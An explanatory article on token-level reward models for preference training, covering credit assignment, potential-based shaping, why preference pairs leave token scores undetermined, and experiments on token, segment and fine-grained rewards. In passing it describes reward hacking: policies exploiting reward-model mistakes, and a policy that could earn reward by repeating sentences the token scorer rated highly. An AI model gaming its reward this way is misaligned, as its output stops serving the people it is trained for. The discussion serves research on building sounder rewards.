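# Token-Level Reward Models in Preference Training and How Well They Generalise

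## From a verdict on two responses to a score for each token

A token-level reward model assigns a score to every token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit that a language model produces one at a time. Researchers build these models for preference training, in which a language model learns to produce responses that people like better. The data for this training consists mostly of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The label doesn't show which sentence or word decided the choice. A token-level reward model is meant to infer this from many such labels, so that training can credit or blame particular words. Its usefulness depends on whether its scores still make sense on text unlike the text it learned from.

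### One score for a whole response

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out an early version for language models, in which people picked the best of four responses and a second model learned to predict their picks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-known version, which produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

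From the pairs the team trained a response-level reward model, which gives a single score to a complete response. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, the usual construction starts from a language model and adds a small output layer. That layer reads the model's internal representation at the last token and turns it into one number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

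P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here R is the score of a complete response, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the labels in the data. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, and they shifted the scores so that demonstrations written by their labellers averaged zero.

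Preference labels are noisy even for whole responses, before anyone tries to divide them among tokens. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out labellers with 69.6%.

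Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy.

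A policy that does nothing but chase the score tends to find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out the reward that common open-source versions of PPO use. Each token receives

−β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

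and the last token receives the score of the whole response on top. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a token that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference model does costs about 0.07. A token that it makes half as probable earns 0.07 back, but over the policy's own text the average charge is never below zero.

### Why one score at the end is a poor teacher

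The penalty is applied at every token, and PPO makes its adjustments token by token, but all the information about quality arrives once, at the end. Suppose a 500-token answer is excellent except for one wrong date, and loses its comparison because of it. The rest of the answer shares the blame for the date. Working out which tokens are responsible for a verdict is called credit assignment.

The problem grows with response length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts early RLHF responses at around 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, and software agents in one reported setup used about 131,000 over some 64 rounds of action. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, scores each response against others for the same prompt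 and gives all its tokens the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs.

Spreading credit evenly across a response's tokens works because the errors cancel over enough samples. A harmless phrase appears in good and bad responses alike, so its undeserved credit and blame roughly balance, while a wrong date is still blamed. The method worked well enough for InstructGPT that labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But cancelling the errors takes extra samples. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute noisier updates and a need for more data to the mismatch between feedback on whole sequences and training on tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) similarly argues that spreading credit evenly dilutes the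 signal when a preference depends on a few tokens.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Researchers describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms to discuss credit for individual tokens. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the text gives the next state, and the process stops when the policy produces an end marker. The transition is deterministic because the same state and token always give the same next state. A token reward, r(state, token), is the score for adding that token at that point, so the same token can have different scores in different places.

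*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of three quantities. The value of a state is the total reward a policy would collect on average from that state to the end. The Q-function gives the expected total if the policy first takes a particular action in that state and then continues as usual. The advantage of an action is its Q-function minus the value of the state, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice there.

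For example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and, treating each word as a token, the policy has generated "It is". It continues with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, then adds a full stop that ends the response. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the reward is 0.9 for "Canberra", −0.1 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for the full stop. The Q-function is then 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 for "Canberra" and −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 for "Sydney", and the value of the state is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The advantages are +0.4 for "Canberra" and −0.6 for "Sydney", so PPO will make "Canberra" more probable and "Sydney" less probable.

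The true value of a state is unknown in practice, so PPO trains an extra network to estimate it from the policy's own samples. That network also outputs a number at every token and can be confused with a token-level reward model. Lambert distinguishes a value function, which estimates all the reward still to come, from a token reward, which is credit for the current token. Value estimates give PPO a rough form of credit assignment even when the only quality score comes at the end, though Zhang notes that their accuracy in language models is debated.

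### Pairs fix totals and nothing finer

The obvious way to learn token rewards from preference pairs is to keep the Bradley–Terry formula and replace the response score with a sum:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(sum of r over the chosen tokens − sum of r over the rejected tokens)

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from this formula, as do Zhong and colleagues. It needs no new labels, only a reward model with an output at every token. It assumes that people compare responses as if they were adding up the merits of each part, but a reader who rejects a whole answer over one false sentence doesn't judge that way. A sum can also favour responses just because they are long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats summed reward as one hypothesis among others, and builds small decision problems in which preferences that follow this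 hypothesis exactly still fail to identify the best action. One of its examples depends on random transitions, which text generation does not have.

Even if the assumption holds perfectly, the preference data leave the score of each token largely undetermined. Suppose the chosen response is "It is Canberra." and the rejected one is "It is Sydney." The table gives three ways to score their tokens.

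| Token | Credit on the right city | All credit at the end | Credit on the wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| is | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |
| full stop after Canberra | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sydney | −0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| full stop after Sydney | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **Total, chosen response** | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Total, rejected response** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

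The predicted preference is σ(1.2 − 0.2) = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73 in every column, so all of these scorings fit the pair equally well. More labels on complete responses cannot distinguish between them, because the formula uses only each response's total score.

The gap has an exact shape. Take two token reward functions, r and r′, that give the same total to every complete response to a prompt. At any point in the text, let Φ (phi) be the amount by which the running total of r′ is ahead of the running total of r. A state contains its whole history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it, and Φ has a single value there. Each new token changes the lead by r′ − r. Hence

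r′(state, token) = r(state, token) + Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Φ is zero at the prompt, because there are no tokens yet, and at the end of any response, because the totals match. Conversely, if Φ is zero at both points, the totals match, because the intermediate Φ terms cancel when summed along a response, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) = 0. In the table, moving from "credit on the right city" to "credit on the wrong city" corresponds to Φ = −1.1 after "It is Canberra", Φ = 0.7 after "It is Sydney", and zero everywhere else.

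Researchers call Φ a potential and use the name potential-based shaping for the change it makes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the equivalence for all trajectories from a single starting state, which matches the case of one prompt. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward up to a potential with the same value at every starting state, ignoring states the process can never reach. Their setting is idealised, with discounted future rewards, unlimited data and labellers whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under that formula, how often people disagree shows how far apart two totals are, whereas perfectly consistent labels would show only which is larger. Real preference data pair responses to the same prompt, so they also leave undetermined a constant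 for each prompt that shifts all its totals together.

Observing the best policy's behaviour would not fully determine the rewards either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to recover rewards from behaviour when training includes a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to the RLHF penalty. It again finds that the rewards are identifiable only up to a potential, apart from choices the policy never makes.

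Verdicts on fragments of responses would help. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under the same ideal conditions, comparisons between pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every possible step. If we cut off both example responses before the full stop, their running totals are 1.1 and 0.1 with credit on the right city, 0 and 0 with all credit at the end, and 0 and 0.8 with credit on the wrong city. A labeller's preference between the two fragments would distinguish these three ways of assigning credit.

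### When the ambiguity is harmless, and when it is not

The gap does not affect which policy is best. The training objective is the expected total reward minus the penalty, and shaping changes neither, so each policy's objective value stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also showed that, without further knowledge of the decision problem, any change other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy come out best.

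In the Canberra example, putting all the credit at the end raises the Q-values after "It is" to 1.2 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney". The value of the state also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8, so the advantages are still +0.4 and −0.6. The advantages also stay the same if the credit goes on the wrong city, because "Canberra" receives −0.2 immediately and 1.2 at the full stop, for a total of 1.0, while "Sydney" receives 0.6 and then loses it, for a total of 0.

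That result holds only if each token's score is added to the scores of all the tokens that follow. If the reward model puts the credit on the wrong city, a method that looks only at the city name's score will train the policy to write "Sydney" (0.6 against −0.2), even though the reward model ranks the two complete responses correctly. Yang and colleagues partly train this way. One of their objectives picks a position in the text and raises the expected score of the single token there, and another weights the words of a supervised example by their token scores. Such methods can work, but they need token scores that are sensible individually, which fitting to preference pairs does not guarantee.

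Preserving the total is not enough by itself. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) multiplies a response's advantage by a weight for each token, with weights that average one, so that the response keeps its total credit and only the placement changes. *S2T-RLHF* likewise divides a sentence's reward among its tokens and, in practice, uses the shares to scale the advantage in PPO. In both cases the token's own share goes straight into the update, with no later share to offset it, so a bad division pushes the policy in a bad direction. Compare *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026), which spreads the outcome of a conversation over its turns with a potential that is zero at both ends, and then trains with PPO on the rewards that follow. There the cancellation does its job. (It does so without discounting. If later rewards count for less, the potential terms need the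 same discount.)

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a borderline case. It takes a response-level reward model and divides its score among the tokens in proportion to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's final representation. Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping and give a proof that the best policy stays the same. However, that guarantee requires the potential to be a fixed function of the state, a condition also stated in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026). Attention weights are computed on the finished response, so a token's weight depends on the words that come after it. The total reward for each response can still be right, and Chan and colleagues blend the old and new rewards to keep it so. But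 because a later word can change an earlier token's share, the reward from a given token onward no longer captures all of that token's effect.

Even if every way of placing the credit leads to the same best policy, placement matters because training may never reach that policy, and placement affects how fast the policy improves. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves for several algorithms that shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of the Q-function. Depending on how good the potential is, shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down.

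Zhong and colleagues calculate how much token scores could help in an idealised search for the best response. With A possible tokens and responses of H tokens, a searcher who sees only final scores must try all A^H responses. A searcher who also sees token scores needs at most A^(ξ+1) tries, where ξ (xi) is small if an ideal language model gives the best response a high probability. With two possible tokens and ξ = 1, finding the best three-token response takes eight tries without token scores and at most four with them. For a twenty-token response, it takes more than a million tries without token scores and still at most four with them. However, the proof uses the ideal model's log-probabilities as the token scores. Preference pairs would be equally consistent with scores that put the whole reward on the last token, and a searcher with those scores would again need more than a million tries.

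Fitting the preference pairs does not determine how the score is spread across tokens, so a useful placement has to come from the design of the network, the starting model, the order of training, or extra labels on parts of responses. Most work on token-level reward models relies on one of these.

### What it means for token scores to generalise

A token-level reward model may have to score familiar meanings in new wording, such as a paraphrase or a translation. It may also have to score new subjects, such as code after training on general chat, or text from a model that writes differently from the one that produced the training pairs. It may have to score unfinished text, although all its training labels were for finished responses. It may be put to a new use, such as guiding the choice of each word, when training tested only its total scores for whole responses. Finally, a policy may be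 strongly optimised against it, repeatedly searching for text that scores highly, whether or not that text is good.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank the chosen response above the rejected one, which checks only each response's total score. All three columns of the Canberra table would pass this test on any subject, but one would still mislead a method that uses the token scores individually. Theory doesn't guarantee reliable scores on unfamiliar text either. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learned reward is applied to states very different from those in its training, its behaviour depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

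"Generalise" can also describe a training recipe or a trained scorer. Suppose a team trains a token scorer on chat data and gets a better chatbot, then trains a fresh scorer on mathematics data and gets a better mathematics model. The recipe has worked on both subjects, but neither scorer has been tested on a subject it was not trained on, and the chat scorer might be useless on algebra. The InstructGPT test on unfamiliar labellers gave evidence about trained models, because each model stayed fixed while the labellers changed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by contrast, includes a version that collects fresh labels as the policy changes and periodically retrains the reward model on them. This is a sensible way to get a good policy, but it does not show how well the old reward model would have scored the new text.

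## A separate token reward model, retrained as the policy changes

The token scorer that Yang and colleagues built in 2023 is a separate network from the policy. It is a small language model with two extra layers on top, which turn the internal representation at each token into a score between 0 and 1. The network reads from left to right, so a token's score depends only on the prompt and the text up to that token, and a single pass scores a whole response. Later comparisons use the method as a baseline called PGG-RM.

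Keeping every token's score between 0 and 1 rules out some of the stranger ways to assign credit. No token can have a negative score, and a response with a total of 6 must spread it over at least six tokens. Judgments of whole responses still don't determine which tokens get the credit. The rule for combining the scores also matters, and Yang and colleagues don't use a plain sum.

### Learning from a ranking

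To produce training data, the current policy writes several responses to one prompt and a judge ranks them. The judge could be a person, but in the 2023 experiments it was an automatic metric. The reward model scores every token, an aggregation function combines each response's scores into one evaluation e, and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible. If response 1 is the best and response K the worst,

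P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(e_k) / (exp(e_k) + exp(e_(k+1)) + … + exp(e_K))

This formula, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of picks, with the best of all K responses picked first, then the best of those left, and so on. If three responses have evaluations of 2, 1 and 0, the first pick in that order has probability 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

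### Ways to combine token scores

Learning rewards from preferences was common in robotics before it was applied to language models, and roboticists usually add up the rewards from each step. This suits a robot that should keep walking for as long as possible, but it works badly for text because every extra token raises the total when scores are positive.

If one response has 20 tokens that each score 0.5 and another has 10 tokens that each score 0.8, the sums are 10 and 8. The model therefore predicts that a judge prefers the longer response with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, although each of its tokens scores lower. If the judge prefers the shorter one, training has to lower the token scores in the longer response until its sum is the smaller of the two, and those scores then partly measure length.

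Yang and colleagues therefore offer three alternatives. With T for the number of tokens in a response and C for the average length of the responses being compared, they are:

- average: (C / T) × the sum of the scores r
- soft maximum: C × β × log(the sum of exp(r / β))
- soft minimum: the same formula with −β in place of β

The factor C only keeps the results on a similar scale to a sum. The temperature β sets how strongly the soft maximum favours the highest score, and the experiments used β = 2. A maximum might suit a text whose success depends on one key word, and a minimum might suit a text that one bad passage would spoil. With C = 15 and β = 2, the four rules give the following results for the example.

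| Rule | 20 tokens at 0.5 | 10 tokens at 0.8 | Higher evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | Longer |
| Average | 7.5 | 12 | Shorter |
| Soft maximum | 97.4 | 81.1 | Longer |
| Soft minimum | −82.4 | −57.1 | Shorter |

Only the average is neutral to length. When all tokens score r, the soft maximum is C × (r + β log T), which grows with T. At β = 2, a response more than about 1.65 times as long as the other always gets the higher soft maximum, because the extra length adds more than 1 inside the brackets and token scores only range from 0 to 1. The soft minimum penalises length just as heavily. Yang and colleagues present both as ways to reduce length bias, but the formulas as written don't reduce it.

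### Two uses for the scores

If there are no good examples to imitate, the policy learns by trial and error with REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-training algorithms. REINFORCE picks a position in the text, lets the policy sample a token there, and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the token's score. Tokens with high scores are reinforced more strongly than those with low scores, so they become more likely over many samples. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling on one token too early. As the Canberra example showed, this kind of update requires each score to be sensible by itself.

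If there are good examples, the policy imitates them, with each token weighted by its share of the example's total score:

loss = −sum of w_t × log(probability of token t), where w_t = r_t / (sum of all r in the example)

Suppose a four-token example scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, so the first token counts nine times as much as the second in training. Bad scores do less harm in this use. They can give unimportant tokens too much weight, but every token the policy learns still comes from a good example.

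### What the original experiments found

The 2023 experiments are early work with very small models. In the first task, the policy was a compact, mostly frozen version of GPT-2 that wrote a five-token prompt for a separate classifier. The classifier read the prompt alongside a review or news item and filled in a label. There were 16 labelled examples per class and no examples of good prompts, so the policy was trained with REINFORCE.

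On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, the prompts gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt, an earlier method that learns from a reward for the whole prompt. They also scored higher than RLPrompt on Yelp reviews (94.7% against 94.2%) and on AG News, a set of news items in four categories (82.8% against 79.7%). Fine-tuning the classifier itself did better on AG News, at 84.9%. The prompts are hardly English, and one of the best for film reviews was "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade". All the prompts had the same length, so length bias couldn't affect this task. The soft maximum raised the AG News result to 83.3%, which Yang and colleagues connect to key words such as "Category", but the gain is much smaller than the spread between runs.

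Longer prompts make credit assignment harder, and the method's lead over RLPrompt grew with prompt length. It scored 86.0% against RLPrompt's 75.8% with 10-token prompts, and 80.9% against 65.2% with 20-token prompts, though nobody had tuned RLPrompt for longer prompts. Both methods got worse as prompts grew. The 20-token prompts consisted largely of repeated words, and one contained "Movie" seven times in a row. A reward model that takes the preceding text as input could learn to give such repeats a low score, but this one apparently hadn't.

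The second task was summarising news articles, with human-written summaries to imitate. The judge ranked sampled summaries by Meteor, a metric that compares a text with a reference. The final test used ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with the reference summary. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure overlap in single words, for the small T5 model that served as the policy.

| Training method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
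|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 39.17 | 28.24 |
| Token weights, average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Token weights, sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Token weights, soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Token weights, soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The improvement is modest. Copying the first three sentences of the article scores 40.10 on CNN/DailyMail, though only 16.30 on XSum, where summaries are much more condensed. The average beat the sum by a small margin, as expected from the argument about length. Yang and colleagues explain the soft maximum's weak result by noting that a few key words don't make a good summary. The soft maximum's preference for longer text may also have contributed.

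To test whether the benefit comes from scoring tokens or just from learning a reward, Yang and colleagues replaced the token scores with one learned score per response and kept the rest of the method. The average of three ROUGE scores fell from 32.63 to 31.69 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.71 to 22.55 on XSum, so scoring individual tokens did help. Twenty evaluators also rated a larger T5 model's summaries of 100 articles. They gave the method 3.61 out of 5, above the best baseline at 3.29 but below the human-written references at 3.88.

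The method is also fairly insensitive to which metric produces the rankings. With the larger T5, replacing Meteor with either of two ROUGE-based metrics changed the average score by at most 0.06. However, each run trained a new reward model on the new rankings, so these experiments did not test how well a reward model trained on one metric's rankings agrees with another metric.

### How long a reward model stays useful

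A reward model trained on the poor prompts a policy writes at first becomes outdated as the policy learns to write good ones. Yang and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model at intervals, starting from the current version and using new rankings of text from the current policy. In the prompt task, they did this every 1,000 steps for the first 6,000 of at most 12,000 steps. In summarisation, they did it every half pass through the data for the first two of five passes.

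Stopping the retraining halfway through saved 25–30% of the computation compared with retraining throughout, and reduced performance only slightly. This is probably because the policy changes most at the beginning. If so, how long a reward model stays useful would depend on how far the policy has moved since the last retraining, and only indirectly on the number of steps.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the reward model once and then keeping it fixed, which is the closest the paper comes to testing whether a reward model still works after the policy has changed. In the prompt task, retraining raised accuracy and made the runs more consistent, although the frozen version was still competitive with the baselines. In summarisation, the frozen version did almost as well as the retrained one, with an average ROUGE score of 32.53 against 32.63 on CNN/DailyMail and 23.58 against 23.71 on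 XSum. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the starting models. T5 could already summarise a little, whereas the small GPT-2 had almost no ability to write useful prompts and so had more to learn.

Another difference between the tasks makes the summarisation result less reassuring. Weighted likelihood applies the reward model only to the human-written summaries, which stay the same however far the policy moves. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a frozen reward model remains useful as the policy's outputs change. However, the reward model had learned from summaries that the policy wrote, and its scores were still useful on summaries that people wrote.

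Each round of retraining needs new rankings, which cost almost nothing when a metric supplies them but a great deal when people do. This expense is mostly not visible in the experiments. Yang and colleagues warn that very noisy rankings could make the token scores meaningless, and that good rankings of more than about seven responses are hard to get. But long rankings add little. On CNN/DailyMail, ranking three responses instead of two raised the average score from 32.52 to 32.63, and ranking nine raised it only to 32.64.

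### The recipe on 8-billion-parameter models

In January 2025 Yang and colleagues added results for much larger models to the front of their paper. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the follow-up project that produced them. The researchers trained policies with PPO and tested them on three sets of chat prompts, with another language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. Arena-Hard measures a similar win rate on harder questions, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations.

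When training started from Llama-3.1 Instruct, the model scored 45.81 on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards and 40.77 with a whole-response reward. The corresponding scores were 49.3 and 36.6 on Arena-Hard, and 7.93 and 7.76 on MT-Bench. When training started from a version of Llama-3 that had only supervised training, the scores were 23.84 and 21.20 on AlpacaEval 2, 26.0 and 18.7 on Arena-Hard, and 7.13 and 7.11 on MT-Bench.

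For each starting model, the team trained a new reward model on roughly 700,000 preference pairs from many sources, without reusing the 2023 reward models, and then trained a new policy against it. Their uploads to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account name yyqoni, include the Llama-3.1 policy trained with token rewards, a whole-response reward model for Llama-3.1 (*meta-llama-3.1-instruct-8b-bandit-rm-700k*), and a token reward model for the weaker Llama-3 (*rlhflow-llama-3-sft-8b-v2-token-rm-700k*). The update therefore shows that learning token rewards works on larger models and with a different algorithm, but it does not show whether any trained reward model would transfer.

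Yin and colleagues also did without periodic retraining. They used the standard two stages, training the reward model first and then leaving it unchanged while PPO made two passes over its prompts. The reward model therefore had to score text from a policy that hadn't written its training pairs, and keep doing so as the policy changed. This worked, which is consistent with the earlier finding about starting points. An 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions needs to change less than a small GPT-2 learning to write prompts, and PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the change further.

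### From tokens to segments

One objection to token rewards, from the same project, is that a token is often only part of a word, and judging part of a word makes little sense. Yin and colleagues show an answer about Buddhism in which some pieces of a word score highly and others don't. When an answer about earthquakes began to repeat itself, the token reward model still gave high scores to tokens in the repeated sentences, even the second time. Answers like these occur during PPO training, so a policy could earn reward by repeating itself.

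They instead score each segment, a short stretch of text that is complete in meaning. They find the segments by measuring a language model's uncertainty about each next token, which tends to be low in the middle of a familiar phrase and high where a new thought begins. Their measure is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. A new segment starts wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff, set at 1.75 in the main experiments. Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average and worked well, while a cutoff of 1.5 gave shorter segments and a weaker policy. The reward model still learns from ordinary preference pairs, without labels for individual segments.

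Yin and colleagues then normalise the raw scores, because typical scores differ between the beginning, middle and end of a response. They fit two simple regressions that predict the mean and spread of segment scores from the position in the response. They subtract the predicted mean from each score and divide by the predicted spread. They then split the result equally among the segment's tokens, so each token in a ten-token segment with a normalised score of 2 gets 0.2.

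In this comparison, each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Starting model | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini Instruct (3.8 billion parameters) | 27.05 / 31.3 | 27.82 / 27.2 | 31.05 / 34.0 |
| Phi-3.1-mini, supervised only (3.8 billion) | 19.39 / 19.5 | 22.48 / 23.2 | 26.19 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3, supervised only (8 billion) | 21.20 / 18.7 | 23.84 / 26.0 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

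Segment rewards did best in every comparison, and on Phi-3-mini token rewards did worse on Arena-Hard than a single score for the whole response. However, a good part of the gain from segment rewards comes from careful scaling. Without normalisation, they raised Phi-3-mini's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 18.89 before PPO to 19.64, far below the whole-response result. Sharing each segment's score among its tokens also helped on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard the policy scored higher without it (39.1 against 34.0), while writing longer answers.

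In one test, Yin and colleagues used a reward model trained on whole responses to score segments during PPO. The policy ended up worse than before training, falling from 18.89 to 14.39 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 25.1 to 11.1 on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers also shrank to less than half their original length. Transfer in the other direction was nearly harmless. When a segment reward model supplied one combined score per response, the policy scored 27.15 on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.9 on Arena-Hard, about the same as with the model trained on whole responses.

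All of these experiments used chat data, and Yin and colleagues left mathematics and code to later work. *Segment Policy Optimization* has since used segments in training on reasoning, estimating an advantage for each one.

### Sentences, noise and the right size of unit

Responses can also be divided into sentences, since punctuation marks where they end. In the Phi-3-mini experiment, Yin and colleagues also split responses at punctuation, including commas. This method scored 25.56 on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.8 on Arena-Hard, lower than segments on both, and produced the longest answers of any method compared. Separate work on sentence-level reward models, also from 2025, uses an attention mechanism to learn how much each sentence should count towards the response's score, whereas Yang and colleagues fixed the rule in advance. This beat a response-level model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a ranking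 test that checks only each response's combined score.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give a simple account of why a middle-sized unit might be best. If a response has K segments, they write the total error as

error = sum over all tokens of (token's true reward − its segment's reward)² + c² × K

The first part is the error from giving unlike tokens the same score, and the second is random noise, which is added once per segment. Suppose six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the noise term c² is 0.1. A single score of 0.5 for all six gives an error of 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. Six separate scores give 0.6, and two segments of three tokens give 0.2. The argument depends on dividing the tokens in the right place, and on a score for a long segment being no noisier than a score for one token.

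The first condition is a problem for their own method, which cuts the response wherever the token reward jumps and so relies on the scores they call noisy. They reduce this problem by ignoring small reversals. Training then skips any segment whose reward conflicts with the verdict on the whole response, such as a correct quotation in a bad answer. Li and colleagues report win rates about 10% higher than training without the method, and an average gain of 1.3% on standard benchmarks.

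*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) examines theoretically whether smaller segments help when each has its own label. If the labels are yes-or-no verdicts, the reward lost during learning falls exponentially with the number of segments. If each label is the segment's total reward, extra segments help surprisingly little. Preference pairs supply neither kind of label, so the result is more relevant to deciding what to ask annotators for than to dividing up existing data.

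Li and colleagues also claim that token scores depend heavily on the reward model and the policy having consistent knowledge. They say that even slight differences in style can make the scores fluctuate dramatically, which makes training on text from another source almost impossible. The experiments by Yang, Yin and their colleagues offer little evidence either way, because they mostly matched the two models. In the main 2023 experiments, the reward model and the policy were built on the same small language model, and in 2025 each reward model started from the same model as the policy it would train.

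## Reward models trained on labelled words and passages

Even when responses are split into segments, a reward model trained on verdicts on whole responses has to infer which segment deserves the credit. Labels on parts of a response remove much of this uncertainty. In the Canberra example, marking just the word "Sydney" as an error would rule out the scoring that credits the wrong city. People can provide these labels. Other language models can too, either by correcting bad text or by inserting errors into good text.

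### Errors that people mark

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, studied long answers to factual questions. They took ambiguous questions from the ASQA dataset and gave the policy the Wikipedia passages needed to answer each one. The policy, a small T5 model, wrote one answer per question, and 15 crowd workers marked what was wrong with the answers. The resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, has marked answers to 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, plus 1,000 training questions for supervised learning and 948 test questions.

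The workers looked for three faults:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that the passages contradict or don't support
- missing information that the passages contain

Annotators highlighted words for the first two kinds of error. Missing information leaves no words in the answer to highlight, so they marked the passage sentences that the answer should have used.

Two workers marked the same 300 answers and seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. For 83% of sub-sentences (the text between commas or semicolons), however, they agreed on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore gave rewards for sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers, but not for single words.

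Each fault has its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models classify each segment as sound (+1) or faulty (−1). The completeness model gives one number to the whole answer and learns from pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. PPO then uses a weighted sum, less the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy:

reward at token t = sum over models k of w_k × R_k(segment ending at t) − drift penalty

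Each reward model contributes only at the last token of each segment it scores. The main experiments used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence, that boiling takes longer there, is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence, that the boiling point is lower there, is relevant and correct, so its reward is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A completeness score of 1 at the end of the answer adds another 0.3.

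Marking one answer to a question took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65. Collecting ordinary preferences took as long and cost as much per question, but the worker could compare four answers in that time. Writing a full answer by hand took about 15 minutes.

Narrow questions also gave the reward models something easier to learn. On the development set the factuality model was right about 77.8% of sentences and the relevance model about 69.6% of sub-sentences. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, while a model trained on overall preferences managed 57.2%, not far above a coin toss. Completeness has no location in the text, so at least part of the gain seems to come from asking about one quality at a time. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Wu and colleagues built the completeness pairs automatically from the workers' corrections.)

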